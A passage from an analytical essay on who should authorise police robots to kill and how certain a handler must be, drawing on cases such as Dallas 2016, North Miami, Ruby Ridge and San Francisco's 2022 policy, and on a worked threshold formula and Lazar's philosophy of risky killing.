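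Harris sued, and in *Harris v. Roderick* (1997) a federal appeals court denied immunity to both Horiuchi and the officials behind the rules. Taking Harris's allegations as true, the judges found that the rules directed snipers to kill people who posed no immediate threat, and called the rules "patently unconstitutional for a police action". Approval from above did not make the shot lawful, and the officials who had given it could be sued even though they had not fired.

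A release condition therefore has to describe a threat. "He is armed" would not be enough in the pharmacy example, because the man might be a customer with a licensed pistol who had caught a fainting woman. "He raises a gun to her head" is much better, though somebody still has to recognise that the object is a gun.

### The *Maersk Alabama*

The US Navy used a better condition for firing in April 2009, when Somali pirates held Richard Phillips, captain of the cargo ship *Maersk Alabama*, in a covered lifeboat. President Obama had approved the use of force if Phillips's life was in imminent danger. The destroyer *Bainbridge* had the lifeboat in tow, with snipers on its stern. In the Navy's account, the destroyer's captain, Frank Castellano, saw a pirate pointing a rifle at Phillips, judged that Phillips was about to die and ordered the snipers to fire. They killed all three pirates aboard,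 and Phillips survived.

Obama set the condition from Washington and left Castellano, who was a short distance from the lifeboat, to judge whether it held. Castellano then gave the snipers an order, but they still had to judge whether they could hit all three men at nearly the same moment, since a surviving pirate could have killed Phillips.

The incident is a good argument for giving conditional authority to a commander who can watch events himself, but a weaker one for giving it to commanders in general. Castellano was close enough to watch the lifeboat, whereas the commander at the pharmacy would have to rely on the handler or the officer at the window to tell him that the condition had been met. Giving the authority to one of those two would be quicker and safer.

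### Who may authorise a police robot to kill

On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 for a short-lived policy that would have let the police use robots to kill in extreme circumstances. The San Francisco Police Department said in its *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) that it had no plans to put firearms on robots. A robot might instead carry an explosive charge to breach a building, or to incapacitate or disorient a violent person inside. The department acknowledged that the charge could kill. Only the chief of police, the assistant chief of operations or the deputy chief of special operations could authorise such a use.

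Reserving the decision for three senior people would probably have made lethal uses rare, and the public would have known whom to question afterwards. But it would still have been unclear who judges the facts at the last moment. A deputy chief might approve the charge based on a report that the suspect is alone, and the handler might then see a child behind the suspect. The department did not say in its statement whether the handler could refuse to detonate the charge, or whether the official had to be watching the video.

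San Francisco requires less seniority to approve a flashbang, a less dangerous explosive that stuns people with light and noise. A tactical team leader can approve one, as can several more senior officers. It makes sense to require a higher rank for a deadlier weapon, but higher-ranking officers usually have a worse view of the room.

The board reversed itself a week after the vote. Under the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy*, effective 22 January 2023, "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." Trained operators may still send robots to critical incidents, and the department must log each use. The policy still covers two "pan disrupters", which can be mounted on a robot and use a shotgun shell to drive water into a suspicious package. The ban therefore applies to how officers use a robot, because some of the equipment could plainly hurt someone.

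The board was voting because of a California law, Assembly Bill 481 (AB 481). According to the San Francisco Police Department, the law requires police to get their local governing body to adopt a public policy before they acquire or use equipment in fourteen categories. San Francisco's supervisors review an annual report and may vote on whether to renew the policy. AB 481 makes elected politicians decide whether the police may have armed robots, and leaves to local policy the question of who may approve a particular killing. The law does not itself ban armed robots, so another Californian city could adopt the rule that San Francisco abandoned.

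Some states go further for drones. North Dakota passed a law in 2015 that bars police from using drones armed with lethal weapons, though it does not ban less lethal ones. Minnesota forbids police to equip drones with any weapons. Guariglia's claim that no laws protect Americans from armed police drones and robots is therefore too sweeping. But these laws are about aircraft, and the robot that killed the Dallas gunman travelled on the ground. A legislature worried about remote killing has little reason to ban armed drones but not armed ground robots.

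German rules on explosives would prohibit many uses like the one in Dallas, no matter who approved the use. policinglaw.info lists North Rhine-Westphalia, Hesse, Rhineland-Palatinate, Thuringia and Lower Saxony among the states that forbid police to use explosives against people. Brandenburg makes an exception for special units facing a terrorist threat, but only if the people targeted are carrying weapons of war, other weapons have failed or clearly would fail, and the police can rule out danger to bystanders with near certainty. Police could hardly meet that last condition while a man was holding a woman by the collar.

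### Whether anyone can still refuse

One objection to armed robots is that they remove a person who could refuse an order to kill. A human marksman told to shoot may see that the suspect is surrendering, or think the order is wrong, and decide not to fire. A robot that is working properly fires whenever it receives the signal.

Ruby Ridge gives this argument some support. The Justice Department's inquiry found that members of an FBI team from Denver objected to the special rules, and that one said, "You've got to be kidding." Others took the rules as permission to shoot. Only Horiuchi fired, but his colleagues may not have had the same opportunity, so this does not prove that they refused. Human marksmen can resist a bad order, but a department would be unwise to count on it.

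The objection seems to confuse a remotely operated robot with an autonomous one. A remotely operated robot has a handler, who can refuse to fire. He is a police officer with a conscience, and in one respect he is better placed to refuse than a marksman at the window, because he is not afraid for his own life.

This reply is right only if the handler knows enough to object. Suppose the robot's camera shows only the man's back, and the commander says, "The officer outside has confirmed a gun. Fire." The handler has no grounds to contradict him. He could refuse because he cannot see the gun himself, but if he has been trained to trust the commander's information, he will probably fire. If the officer outside was only guessing, the handler would repeat the soldiers' mistake in *McCann* while believing he had acted rightly. A human marksman can be badly placed too, but he can sometimes shift position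 or ask the officer beside him.

The handler's refusal may also have little effect if somebody else can take over the controls. A commander who wants to overrule a marksman would have to find another marksman with a line of fire. To overrule the handler, he might only need to give the tablet to a more willing officer or press the button himself, because the robot is already aiming at the man. A department that values a second person's conscience in the decision would therefore have to forbid the commander to replace a handler merely for declining to fire.

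It could also require the handler to confirm the release condition himself, or to hear directly from the person who can see it. The officer at the window would then say "I can see a pistol in his right hand" or "I can see something dark", and the handler would know what he was relying on. This would not help if both had a poor view, but it would stop the commander from turning a guess into an instruction.

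Refusal can also do harm, since the woman in ending C would still have died if the commander had approved in time but the handler had refused. A handler's conscience can be mistaken, and one who will not kill anyone under any circumstances should not have the job. The case for letting him refuse is strongest when he has seen something that the commander has not, such as the man lowering his arm. It is weaker when they have the same facts but disagree about whether to fire, though even then it seems wrong to compel someone to kill a person he believes to be harmless.

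The reply about the handler does not apply to an autonomous robot. The people who write its release condition can refuse to write it, and an officer can refuse to switch the robot on, but they would be objecting to a kind of shot rather than a particular one. If the man in the pharmacy raised a phone to his ear beside the woman's head and the robot classified it as a gun, nobody could stop the shot by refusing, unless a person was also watching and had time to intervene.

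## How sure the decider must be

The release condition "he raises a gun to her head" is useful only if somebody can tell that it has been met. The handler at the pharmacy will never be certain, and the woman may die if he waits until he is. How much doubt he can accept depends partly on what he is unsure about.

### What the handler can get wrong

The decider may be wrong about what the object is. It could be a gun, a replica gun or a phone, and a sharper camera might only make a replica look more convincing.

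He may also misunderstand who is threatening whom, or fail to see that nobody is, as in ending B. In *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, the roboticist Colledanchise (2021) imagines a police drone searching an abandoned building where people are playing airsoft, a game with replica guns that fire plastic pellets. The drone detects a woman shooting at a man and stuns her with a Taser. Colledanchise calls such scenes "apparent threats" and points out that they deceive people too. For example, three Swedish police officers shot dead a disabled man who was carrying a toy gun.

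Even if the man is a hostage-taker with a gun, he may not be about to use it. Video is not much help in telling whether he is, and a negotiator who has been talking to him for an hour may be a better judge than the handler.

Finally, the shot may hit the woman. The handler can probably judge this risk better than the others, and can sometimes reduce it by moving the robot.

A handler can easily merge these doubts into a single feeling that the man is "a threat", and so overestimate the danger. Suppose he is 90% sure that the object is a gun. If it is a gun, he is 90% sure that the man is threatening her with it, and if the man is threatening her, he is 90% sure that the man will shoot. The handler may feel about 90% sure overall, but the chance that all three are true is only about 73%.

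### A threshold for firing

The numbers in this example are invented. Let p be the chance that the man is a real attacker, meaning that he is threatening the woman with a weapon. Let r be the chance that a real attacker kills her if the robot does not fire now, and q the chance that he kills her even if it does. The shot has a chance m of killing the man and a chance k of killing the woman.

Counting only innocent deaths, firing is better than holding fire when

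p(r − q) > (1 − p)m + k

The left side is the chance that the shot saves the woman from an attacker. The right side is the chance that it kills an innocent man, plus the chance that it kills her by accident.

Suppose r is 0.5, q is 0.1, m is 0.9 and k is 0.05. Then p must exceed about 0.73, so the handler should fire only if he is more than about 73% sure that the man is a real attacker.

This calculation treats killing someone as no worse than letting someone die, which many philosophers reject. If a death that the police cause counts three times as much as one they fail to prevent, the right side triples and p must exceed about 0.92. The factor of three is arbitrary. The factor also applies to the risk of hitting the woman, which is debatable because the shot is for her benefit. If that risk is not tripled, the threshold is about 0.89.

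The threshold also changes with the situation:

| Situation | Killing counts the same as letting die | Killing counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Gun at her head (r = 0.9) | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Man talking calmly (r = 0.2) | 0.95 | Never fire |
| Woman partly in the line of fire (k = 0.2) | 0.85 | Never fire |

"Never fire" means that even certainty about the man's state would not justify the shot. If he is calm, the shot lowers his chance of killing the hostage from 20% to 10%, but has a 5% chance of killing her itself. If a death caused by the shot counts three times as much as one caused by the man, that 5% counts as 15%, which outweighs the 10-point reduction.

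A rule such as "be 95% sure he has a gun" is therefore too strict in some incidents and too lax in others. The 0.56 threshold in the table is also hard to accept, because it would let the police shoot a man who had a 44% chance of being innocent. Anyone who finds that shocking probably thinks killing is worse than letting die.

A department that also gives its robot a less lethal weapon should expect the handler to be surer before he uses the rifle. Suppose the robot has a stun device with a 5% chance of killing the man and a 1% chance of killing the woman, but a real attacker would still have a 30% chance of killing her after it is used. With the original r, and counting all deaths equally, using the device is better than doing nothing once p exceeds 0.24. The rifle becomes the best choice only when p is above about 0.85, compared with 0.73 when the robot has no stun device.

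### What a gun alarm is worth

Software that looks for guns in the robot's video might raise the handler's confidence. Suppose it catches 95% of guns and wrongly flags 10% of harmless objects. The chance that a flagged object is a gun also depends on how likely it was to be a gun beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95%.

If 60 of the men in 100 incidents like the one at the pharmacy have guns, the software flags 57 of the guns and 4 of the 40 harmless objects. So 57 of its 61 alarms are right, and an alarm raises the chance of a gun from 60% to about 93%.

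If only 20 of the men have guns, the software flags 19 of the guns and 8 of the 80 harmless objects, so 19 of the 27 alarms are right, or about 70%. The same alarm might justify a shot in the first group but not in the second.

The value of p is even lower than 93%, because an armed man may not be an attacker. If the handler thinks that 90% of armed men in this position would be attackers, p is about 0.84, which is above the lower threshold in the original example but below the higher one.

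The starting figure matters a lot, and the police may have little to base it on except the caller. They must avoid counting the caller's report twice. If the handler starts at 60% because someone reported a gun, and the commander then tells him "we have a report of a gun", he has learned nothing new. Running the software again on the next frame of video adds little, since whatever made a phone look like a gun in one frame will probably still be there in the next.

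### What the formula leaves out

The formula compares firing now with not firing now, but the handler may be able to fire ten seconds later. The only risk in waiting is then that the man kills the hostage in those ten seconds, or that the robot loses its shot. If that risk is 2% and the man is about to turn towards the camera, the handler should wait.

It also leaves out bystanders, nearby officers and nonfatal injuries. And it gives no weight to the death of a real attacker, which is a problem if he is psychotic. If his death counted as an innocent one, the shot would never be worth it with these numbers, because it would have a 90% chance of killing him and reduce the woman's risk by only 40 percentage points. Anyone who accepts Thomson's view of innocent attackers can leave his death out, but that is much harder to justify on McMahan's view.

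A bigger practical problem is that nobody can measure r for a particular man. Handlers can therefore choose the value that supports what they already want to do, a high r if they want to fire and a low one if they don't. The formula is more useful for identifying which doubts matter than for deciding when to shoot.

### Whether rights can be added up

Many people will object to the whole calculation. A man who has caught a fainting woman has a right not to be killed, and he keeps that right even if most men who look like him on camera are murderers.

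The objection looks strong over many incidents. Suppose the police face 100 incidents with the original numbers, in which 75 of the men are real attackers, and fire every time. They save 30 women, but kill 5 women by accident and 22 or 23 innocent men. In total they kill 27 or 28 innocent people, and two or three fewer innocent people die than if they had held fire.

In *Duty and Doubt*, the philosopher Seth Lazar believes in rights of this kind but thinks that people who respect them should still use probabilities. He keeps decision theory's practice of weighing each consideration by how likely it is to apply, but rejects its rule that one must always choose the option with the highest expected total. The weights can reflect the view that a duty not to harm is stronger than a duty to help, so counting a killing three times is a legitimate way to express a moral belief, even if the number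 three is a guess.

Lazar also distinguishes reasons that justify an act from reasons that require it. He thinks he may turn a trolley away from ten people towards two, and may save his own son instead of the ten, but may not turn a trolley onto two people to save his son. Saving ten people can therefore justify killing two without requiring him to let his son die. Saving the woman in the pharmacy might likewise justify a shot without requiring the handler to take it.

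Lazar argues that risky decisions would be impossible if a man's right to life could not be compared with a woman's chance of rescue. Two incomparable considerations would remain incomparable even when one of them was very unlikely to apply. Even a one-in-a-million chance that the hostage-taker was innocent would then leave the police with no way to choose between firing and holding fire.

Another way to protect the innocent man would be to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the standard for criminal convictions, before anyone fires. In *In dubious battle*, Lazar (2018) considers such a standard for killing and concludes that it faces "insurmountable obstacles".

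*Duty and Doubt* raises a difficulty for any rule that lets people ignore unlikely possibilities. Suppose the handler may ignore any possibility with less than a 5% chance. He thinks there is a 12% chance that the object is harmless, so he cannot ignore that possibility. But if he divides it into a 4% chance of a phone, a 4% chance of a wallet and a 4% chance of a glasses case, the rule lets him ignore all three.

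Police still have good reasons to want a fixed standard. A handler cannot do this arithmetic while a man is shouting at a hostage, and investigators can more easily check whether the handler followed a clear rule. Lazar himself says that decision theory usually sets out what makes an act permissible rather than a procedure for people to follow. The police could do the arithmetic when they write the release condition, and demand stronger evidence where the man is calm or the hostage is in the line of fire.

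### Killing on weak evidence

In *Risky Killing*, Lazar (2017) argues that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was that the victim was innocent. In his example, a demolition worker hears that a sniper is killing people at a rally. She sees a man on a building holding a camera with a long lens, mistakes him for the sniper, and blows up the building, killing him.

In one version, a radio report has named the building and she has checked the man through a telescope, so she is 99% sure that he is the sniper. In the other, she can see him only dimly and thinks there is a 20% chance that he is. Most philosophers would say that she is more to blame in the second version, or that her evidence did not justify what she did. Lazar argues that the killing itself is also a more serious wrong, because it shows less respect for the man and makes his safety depend more on luck.

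He also thinks that the wrong grows faster as the victim's innocence becomes more likely. If so, using a multiplier of three for every killing is too simple. It should be small when the evidence against the man is very strong and much larger when the handler is close to guessing.

Lazar measures risk by what the killer sincerely believes, provided the belief is sane. By this measure, a handler who carelessly convinces himself that a phone is a gun commits a less serious wrong than one who admits his doubts and fires anyway. This may be correct as a judgement about disrespect, but it would be a bad standard for authorising a shot, because police departments need people to notice and report their doubts. American courts already judge officers by what a reasonable officer would have believed.

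### North Miami

On 18 July 2016, police in North Miami received a call about a man with a gun at an intersection. The man was Arnaldo Rios-Soto, who has severe developmental disabilities and had run out of his group home holding a silver toy truck. His caretaker, Charles Kinsey, had followed him and was directing traffic around him. Officer Jonathan Aledda mistook Rios-Soto for a hostage-taker and fired three shots at him, all of which missed him and one of which hit Kinsey in the hip.

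*Jonathan Matthew Aledda v. The State of Florida* (Scales, 2022), the appeal court's opinion, describes what the officers knew. Kinsey had raised his hands and told the first two to arrive, Crespo and Bernadeau, that the object was a toy. Aledda was 152 feet (about 46 metres) away. The officer nearest him thought the object looked like a gun but wasn't certain, and a commander said over the radio that Rios-Soto seemed to be loading it. Aledda reported that he had a clear shot and asked a supervisor whether to fire, but nobody answered. Bernadeau then said over the radio that the object did not appear to be a gun, but Aledda apparently did not hear. He saw Rios-Soto swing the object towards Kinsey and fired, though no other officer did.

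The police as a group had much better evidence than Aledda, the officer who fired. He took the commander's remark as confirming what he had seen, but both men were misreading the same shiny object from a distance, so the remark was not strong independent evidence. Kinsey was right beside the object, but an officer who already took him for a hostage might have dismissed his words as something a gunman had forced him to say.

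Even if Aledda had been right, the shots would have wounded the hostage and left the hostage-taker unhurt and still armed.

Aledda's lawyer told the trial court that the officer's tactical training set three criteria for firing in a hostage situation. An officer must reasonably believe that the suspect has a hostage, the suspect must show by words or actions that he may harm the hostage, and the officer must reasonably believe that the suspect is able to do so. These criteria are sensible, but "may harm" could describe almost any hostage-taker, and none of them covers the chance of hitting the hostage. In the formula, they concern p and, loosely, r, but not k.

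Prosecutors charged Aledda with attempted manslaughter and culpable negligence. In Florida, culpable negligence means something close to reckless disregard for life. A first jury acquitted him of negligence towards Rios-Soto and could not agree on the other charges. In June 2019 a second jury acquitted him of attempted manslaughter but convicted him of misdemeanour negligence towards Kinsey, and he received a year's probation.

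The appeal court overturned the conviction in February 2022 because the trial judge had not let Aledda's tactical commander testify about his training. It ordered a new trial but did not decide that the shooting was reasonable. State Attorney Katherine Fernandez Rundle called the decision disappointing to everyone who thought the shooting "unnecessary and incorrect" (*Statement by State Attorney Katherine Fernandez Rundle regarding Appellate Decision*, 2022). Her office dropped the case the next month, according to the Miami Herald's *After overturned conviction, Miami prosecutors won't retry cop*. Aledda had already served his sentence, and she thought another conviction would probably add little to it. Who deserves blame for such mistakes is a separate question from how sure Aledda should have been before he fired.

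Bernadeau's message could have prevented the shooting if it had reached Aledda, or if he had waited for an answer to his question. That is a good reason for a robot's handler to hear directly from whoever can see the object.

### Three hostages in Gaza

On 15 December 2023, Israeli soldiers fighting in Shejaiya, a district of Gaza City, killed three Israeli hostages they had mistaken for enemies. Soldiers in combat face dangers that police rarely do, but the case is relevant here because the soldiers misinterpreted evidence about hostages.

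According to the Israeli army's own account, *The Findings of the Investigation into the Circumstances of the Deaths* (2023), the three men were shirtless and one was waving a white flag. A soldier with a limited view of them fired and killed two, and the third fled. About fifteen minutes later, a battalion commander heard him shouting for help in Hebrew, ordered the soldiers to hold fire and called for him to come out. Two soldiers who did not hear the order over the noise of a tank killed him.

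There had been other clues. Five days earlier, soldiers had heard cries of "help" and "hostages" in Hebrew from a building and suspected an ambush. The day before the killings, a drone filmed signs reading "SOS" and "Help, 3 hostages" on a building 200 metres from where the men later died. The soldiers suspected a trap there too, partly because of blue barrels like those they had seen at booby-trapped sites.

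Their suspicion had some basis, since the army says that militants had tried to lure soldiers into rigged buildings before. But a sign that might be a trick can still be evidence of real hostages. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that hostages would put up such a sign 80% of the time and ambushers 20% of the time. Seeing the sign should then quadruple the soldiers' odds that they are facing hostages rather than ambushers. The sign would support the ambush theory only if ambushers were more likely than hostages to put one up.

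The same mistake could happen at the pharmacy. If the woman shouts "he's helping me", the police may assume that the man has told her to say it. He may have, but she would be more likely to shout it if he were innocent than if he were holding her hostage, so the handler should become less sure that the man is a hostage-taker.

The army's chief of staff concluded that the killings were preventable. The men were not moving threateningly, and he said that soldiers who face no immediate threat and have not clearly identified an enemy should take a moment to check before firing. In the formula's terms, r was very low, so the soldiers had little to lose by waiting.

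### Fremont

On 24 July 2026, callers told police in Fremont, California, that a man with a firearm was holding two people in a meeting room at a home for the elderly. Officers found him and shot him dead. KTVU's *Fremont police shoot and kill allegedly armed suspect who held 2 hostages* reports that no one else was hurt. Putman (2026), in *BWC*, reports that body-camera video shows him pointing an airsoft gun at the hostages and officers.

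California law requires the state's Department of Justice to investigate when police shoot an unarmed civilian. CBS News' *Armed man holds 2 hostages at Fremont senior living center* reports that local investigators called in the department after examining the weapon. KTVU's *AG investigating deadly Fremont police shooting of 62-year-old man* (2026) confirmed the state investigation a few days later.

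Better communication might have kept Kinsey from being shot, but it is hard to see how the Fremont officers could have known that the gun was a replica. Gun-detection software would probably not have helped, because it may well misidentify an airsoft gun that looks real to an officer. Callers, officers and software could all have made the same mistake.

The man with the replica also differs from the man in ending B, who did nothing to make anyone fear for the hostage's life. He points the replica at her to make people believe he may kill her, so he is at least partly responsible if the police make the mistake he intended. He may still be less liable to be killed than a man with a real gun.

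The threshold depends heavily on whether the police count the death of a man with a replica weapon as an innocent death. With the original numbers, and assuming that one in five apparent attackers has only a replica, the threshold rises from 0.73 to about 0.78 if they do not count it, and to about 0.91 if they count it in full. Departments would therefore have to decide how much a bluffer's life counts before they could say how sure a handler must be.

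Demanding proof that the gun is real would go too far. In October 2026 a sheriff's deputy in Greene County, North Carolina, killed an armed man who was holding a woman in a vehicle after a crash. *N.C. Deputy Ends Hostage Standoff With Fatal Shot That Saves Woman* (Price, 2026) reports that the man had refused to release her when deputies tried to persuade him, and that she was unhurt. A requirement to rule out a replica before firing would have stopped a handler from firing in Fremont, but it would probably have stopped him in Greene County too.

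## What changes when the person deciding is far away

How sure a handler can be depends partly on where he is. Nobody in the pharmacy can shoot a handler two kilometres away, so he has less reason to hurry than the officer at the window. But he sees and hears only what the robot sends him. In Dallas in 2016, the man who approved a killing by robot decided on his way to a hospital.

### Dallas, July 2016

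On the evening of 7 July 2016, about 800 people marched through central Dallas to protest against police killings of black men. Just before nine o'clock Micah Johnson, a former army reservist, parked near the march and opened fire on the police. He killed five officers and wounded about a dozen other people. Wanebo, who reconstructs the night mostly from press reports, says police cornered Johnson in a community college within about fifteen minutes of the first shot.

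Johnson was in an alcove off a second-floor hallway, behind a brick corner. Officers coming from the stairwell would have had to cross about nine metres of bare hallway to reach him. The only other way in was a door almost beside him. The hallway had no windows, so snipers outside could not help.

Police negotiated with him for several hours. He sang, laughed, asked how many officers he had killed and claimed to have planted bombs. The two sides also exchanged fire several times.

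At about half past midnight the police chief, David Brown, left the city's emergency operations centre for a press conference and asked for creative plans to end the standoff. When he returned fifteen minutes later, officers proposed putting a bomb on a robot and driving it round the corner. Brown decided to approve the plan on his way to the hospital to meet the families of the dead officers.

Bomb squad officers loaded a pound (about 450 grams) of plastic explosive onto the arm of a bomb-disposal robot and drove the robot down the hallway from the stairwell. Johnson shot at it but did not stop it. Just before 1.30 a.m., about 45 minutes after Brown first heard the plan, the officers detonated the charge and killed Johnson.

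In Dallas, the bomb squad was in the same building as Johnson, and the person far away was the chief, Brown. He had time to think, but he depended on other people to tell him what was happening in the hallway. If Johnson had thrown down his rifle while the robot was rolling towards him, Brown could not have noticed in time to call it off, and somebody at the college would have had to do it.

Dallas is a poor guide to the pharmacy because Johnson had no hostage, although about fifty students and staff were still in lockdown elsewhere in the building. The police had no doubt that Johnson was the gunman, and nobody was standing next to him, or they could hardly have considered a bomb. Their officers could also stay behind cover while Brown decided, which a hostage cannot do. Dallas is more useful as an example of how police decide to kill when they have an hour to think.

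### Whether time to think should count against the police

Under *Graham*, courts make allowances for officers who have to decide in a split second. Wanebo thinks this is fair to an officer who suddenly faces a knife. If she grabs her pistol instead of her Taser, she is acting out of fear and training, and a court that has months to analyse her choice should not blame her for failing to do the same analysis. But an officer with two hours can do some of that analysis, and he argues that courts should defer to her less.

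He borrows a historical argument from *Garner*. The old rule that police could kill an escaping felon came from a time when they could kill almost only at arm's length, so anyone they were trying to stop was close enough to hurt them. Guns removed that reason, but the Supreme Court took about a century to change the rule. Robots now let police kill round corners, unseen and in safety, and Wanebo would like the law to catch up sooner. His proposed "Dallas test" is not limited to robots, though. It would cover any use of deadly force by an officer who had time to think, and would add four factors to *Graham*:

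- How long the officers had to decide. If they had only an instant, most of the test falls away.
- Whether they had a less deadly option, and whether they considered it. The option must be to hand, physically able to work and likely to end the incident safely. Tear gas is impractical outdoors in a windstorm, for example, and pointless against a man with a gas mask.
- Whether the situation was static or kept changing. Police in a three-hour car chase have had three hours but little chance to think.
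- Whether the person was an imminent threat or merely in a position to become one. Wanebo's example is Laquan McDonald, a teenager who walked through Chicago with a small folding knife while officers followed him and called for a Taser. An officer who had just arrived shot him sixteen times, although he was not attacking anyone.

Asking about less deadly options would change the law most. The Supreme Court has said repeatedly that police need not use the least intrusive means, and many lower courts treat the alternatives as irrelevant. Wanebo imagines a man charging at an officer with a baseball bat. In one version, the officer drops a bottle of water to draw her pistol. In the other, she drops a Taser she was already aiming at him. A court that asks only whether police may shoot a man who charges with a bat will treat the two cases alike.

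Wanebo concludes that the Dallas bombing was reckless but reasonable, and therefore constitutional. It was reckless because only Johnson could have told the police where his bombs were, and because the blast might have set off any he was carrying. But Wanebo thinks the alternatives were worse. Officers had no line of sight for a Taser, a stun grenade would have gained them only a couple of seconds, and tear gas might have made Johnson charge at them out of the cloud. Wanebo started out believing that the killing was a summary execution in revenge for the five officers, but he says that working through the factors changed his mind.

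Wanebo's conclusion depends heavily on the bombs, which turned out not to exist. He concedes that if the only danger had been in the hallway, the threat might not have counted as imminent, since the police had held both ends of the hallway for four hours without a casualty. He considers Johnson an imminent threat because Johnson might have used a phone to set off a bomb elsewhere. Brown, however, worried mainly that Johnson would suddenly charge and kill more officers. Wanebo also admits that it is unclear whether the police thought through the alternatives as he does. His own test depends on whether they did, so reasons he worked out afterwards should not count for much.

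Waiting may also have been a better option than he allows. He mentions a gunman in Palm Springs, California, who three months later shot three officers, killing two, then barricaded himself in his home and exchanged fire with a tactical team. Police captured him alive after twelve hours. Johnson's violence and defiance do not justify treating him differently, though his bomb threats may.

Wanebo's test would be of little use in a hostage incident if courts applied it only to the moment of firing. A man with a gun to a woman's head is an imminent threat throughout, and he may give the handler half a second's warning. But the police may have had three hours to choose the robot's weapon, settle who could approve a shot and write a release condition. A court could judge that planning more strictly than the decision to fire. The European court did something similar in *McCann* when it excused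 the soldiers but not the people who had planned the operation.

### What distance does to judgement

A robot's handler is in no danger, so he can try things that would be too risky for an officer. Wanebo describes a standoff with a man lying in a dip in an open field with a rifle. In the seventh hour, police distracted him with loudspeakers and a low-flying helicopter while a robot crept up behind him and took the rifle with its arm. He soon surrendered.

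Methods gentler than shooting can still kill, and hostages may be especially exposed to them. In the 2002 Moscow theatre siege, the authorities used an anaesthetic gas to knock out everyone inside before troops went in, and the gas killed more than a hundred hostages. A handler considering gas from a safe distance should not treat it as a harmless alternative to a shot.

Someone deciding from a distance also has less information. The ACLU, an American civil-liberties organisation, warned after Dallas that officers acting remotely lack the all-round awareness of someone on the scene, and so may use force wrongly or on the wrong person. In hostage incidents, they may well miss important sounds. The Cypriot authorities stormed Lefteris Andronicou's flat partly because they could hear his fiancée screaming. A handler with silent video of the pharmacy would not hear the woman say that the man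 was helping her, so a microphone on the robot would help.

It is less clear that distance makes people calm. A post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics, points out that although a robot feels no fear, its operator is still in the middle of a crisis. The post also suggests that distance may make people more willing to kill, citing experiments in which the psychologist Joshua Greene asked people whether they would kill one person to stop a runaway trolley from killing five. 31% said yes if they had to push the victim off a footbridge by hand, compared with 59% if they could use a switch and 63% if the footbridge was also far away.

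According to the post, willingness to kill doubles when the killing is remote. Most of the increase, 28 percentage points, comes from using a switch instead of pushing the victim off the footbridge. Moving the person deciding away from the footbridge adds only four points. A police marksman already kills by pulling a trigger, so giving him a robot mainly adds distance. Greene's subjects were also deciding whether to sacrifice an innocent person, whereas a handler will usually believe that he is shooting an attacker.

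Answers about an imaginary trolley may be a bad guide to what a trained officer does under stress, and the post leaves open how stress and distance interact. Greene's figures give little reason to think that handlers will kill more readily than marksmen. The stolen rifle is no better evidence that they will be more restrained, because it is a single success and may not be typical of how handlers behave.

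### Whether safe force will be used too readily

The ACLU's biggest concern is that police might send in armed robots too often, even if handlers judge each shot well. Robots make force easier and less risky for officers to use, and they are getting cheaper. The organisation accepts that killing by remote control may be appropriate in extraordinary cases, but it expects more misuse of Tasers and tear gas, because police think less is at stake when they use them.

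The Dallas case gives this argument some support. Brown said that officers could get a shot at Johnson only by exposing themselves to grave danger. Without the robot, the police would probably have gone on waiting or accepted that danger. The robot made killing Johnson the safest course for them, and they took it within about an hour of asking for new ideas.

However, Wanebo knew of no other police killing by robot when his article appeared in 2018. This is only weak evidence of restraint, because departments without armed robots had no opportunity to overuse them. The prediction about less lethal weapons would be easier to check if departments recorded every use of force by robot and what they would have done without the robot.

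Police can use force more often without overusing it, because danger to officers discourages justified as well as unjustified force. At a primary school in Uvalde, Texas, in 2022, a gunman killed nineteen children and two teachers, and police waited more than an hour before entering the classroom. If fear kept them out, a safer way in might have saved lives. Fear can also make officers shoot too early. Removing the danger could therefore prevent some wrongful shootings and some wrongful delays, but it could also tempt police to use force where they would otherwise have talked or waited. That temptation is probably greatest with weapons such as pepper spray, because a mistake is less likely to kill someone and lead to an investigation.

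### Robots that negotiate and robots that kill

The philosopher Patrick Lin objects that arming robots destroys trust in the robots that police use to negotiate. A suspect who steps outside to take a phone from a robot has to believe that it is carrying only a phone. After Dallas, he might reasonably doubt that. A suspicious hostage-taker may refuse the phone or put a gun to the hostage's head whenever a robot appears.

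Police had used the same robot to negotiate and to carry a weapon long before Dallas. At Ruby Ridge, according to Wanebo, agents strapped a shotgun to a robot they were using to try to persuade the Weaver family to surrender. It is unclear whether the robot could fire it. Members of the family removed the shotgun, and the agent in charge later called arming the robot an "oversight". The family had little reason to trust an offer to talk from an armed robot.

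Still, "destroys" is too strong, because police robots were still of some use. Wanebo cites press reports of two standoffs that ended with a robot's help in the months after the bombing. In Dallas itself, less than a week later, a woman surrendered after police sent a robot and then tear gas into a house. That September, police in St Paul, Minnesota, used a robot to help end a standoff with a man. Neither report shows that the suspect trusted the robot, and the tear gas may have been the main reason the woman in Dallas surrendered.

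A department could try to preserve trust by keeping its armed robots separate from the ones that carry phones. The suspect cannot inspect either kind, so he would have to take the department's word for it, and if the department deceived a suspect even once, later negotiators could no longer rely on that assurance. A complete ban on armed robots would let a negotiator truthfully say, "None of our robots has a weapon," but the robot could not then save the woman in ending A.

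### The school drones flown from Austin

American schools are testing a system that lets pilots use force from much farther away than the Dallas bomb squad did. Campus Guardian Angel, made by Mithril Defense in Austin, Texas, keeps small drones in boxes around a school. When a teacher raises the alarm, pilots in Austin fly the drones at the attacker.

Police1's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* reports that Deltona High School in Florida began using the system in autumn 2026, the first school in the country to do so. The plan was for 39 drones in a school of 1,700 students (Blad, 2026, *Drones to Stop School Shootings*). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* lists two more schools in Florida's pilot, Boyd H. Anderson High School near Fort Lauderdale and Godby High School in Tallahassee. It also lists five schools in Georgia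 and one in Colorado, John Adams Academy.

Most of this is still a plan. Officials said the system was not yet working in at least five of the participating schools. The Broward County school district, which includes Boyd H. Anderson, said it had not evaluated or authorised any particular capability, including pepper spray.

The company says it aims to launch drones within five seconds of an alert, reach the attacker within 15 and incapacitate him within 60. So far it has pursued these goals only in drills and demonstrations. HPPR's *Texas company pitches drone response to school shootings* (2026) describes one drill with police at a school in Boerne, Texas, during the winter holidays. The drones can knock down a punching dummy by flying into it, but that doesn't show whether they could stop an attacker who is running or shooting at them.

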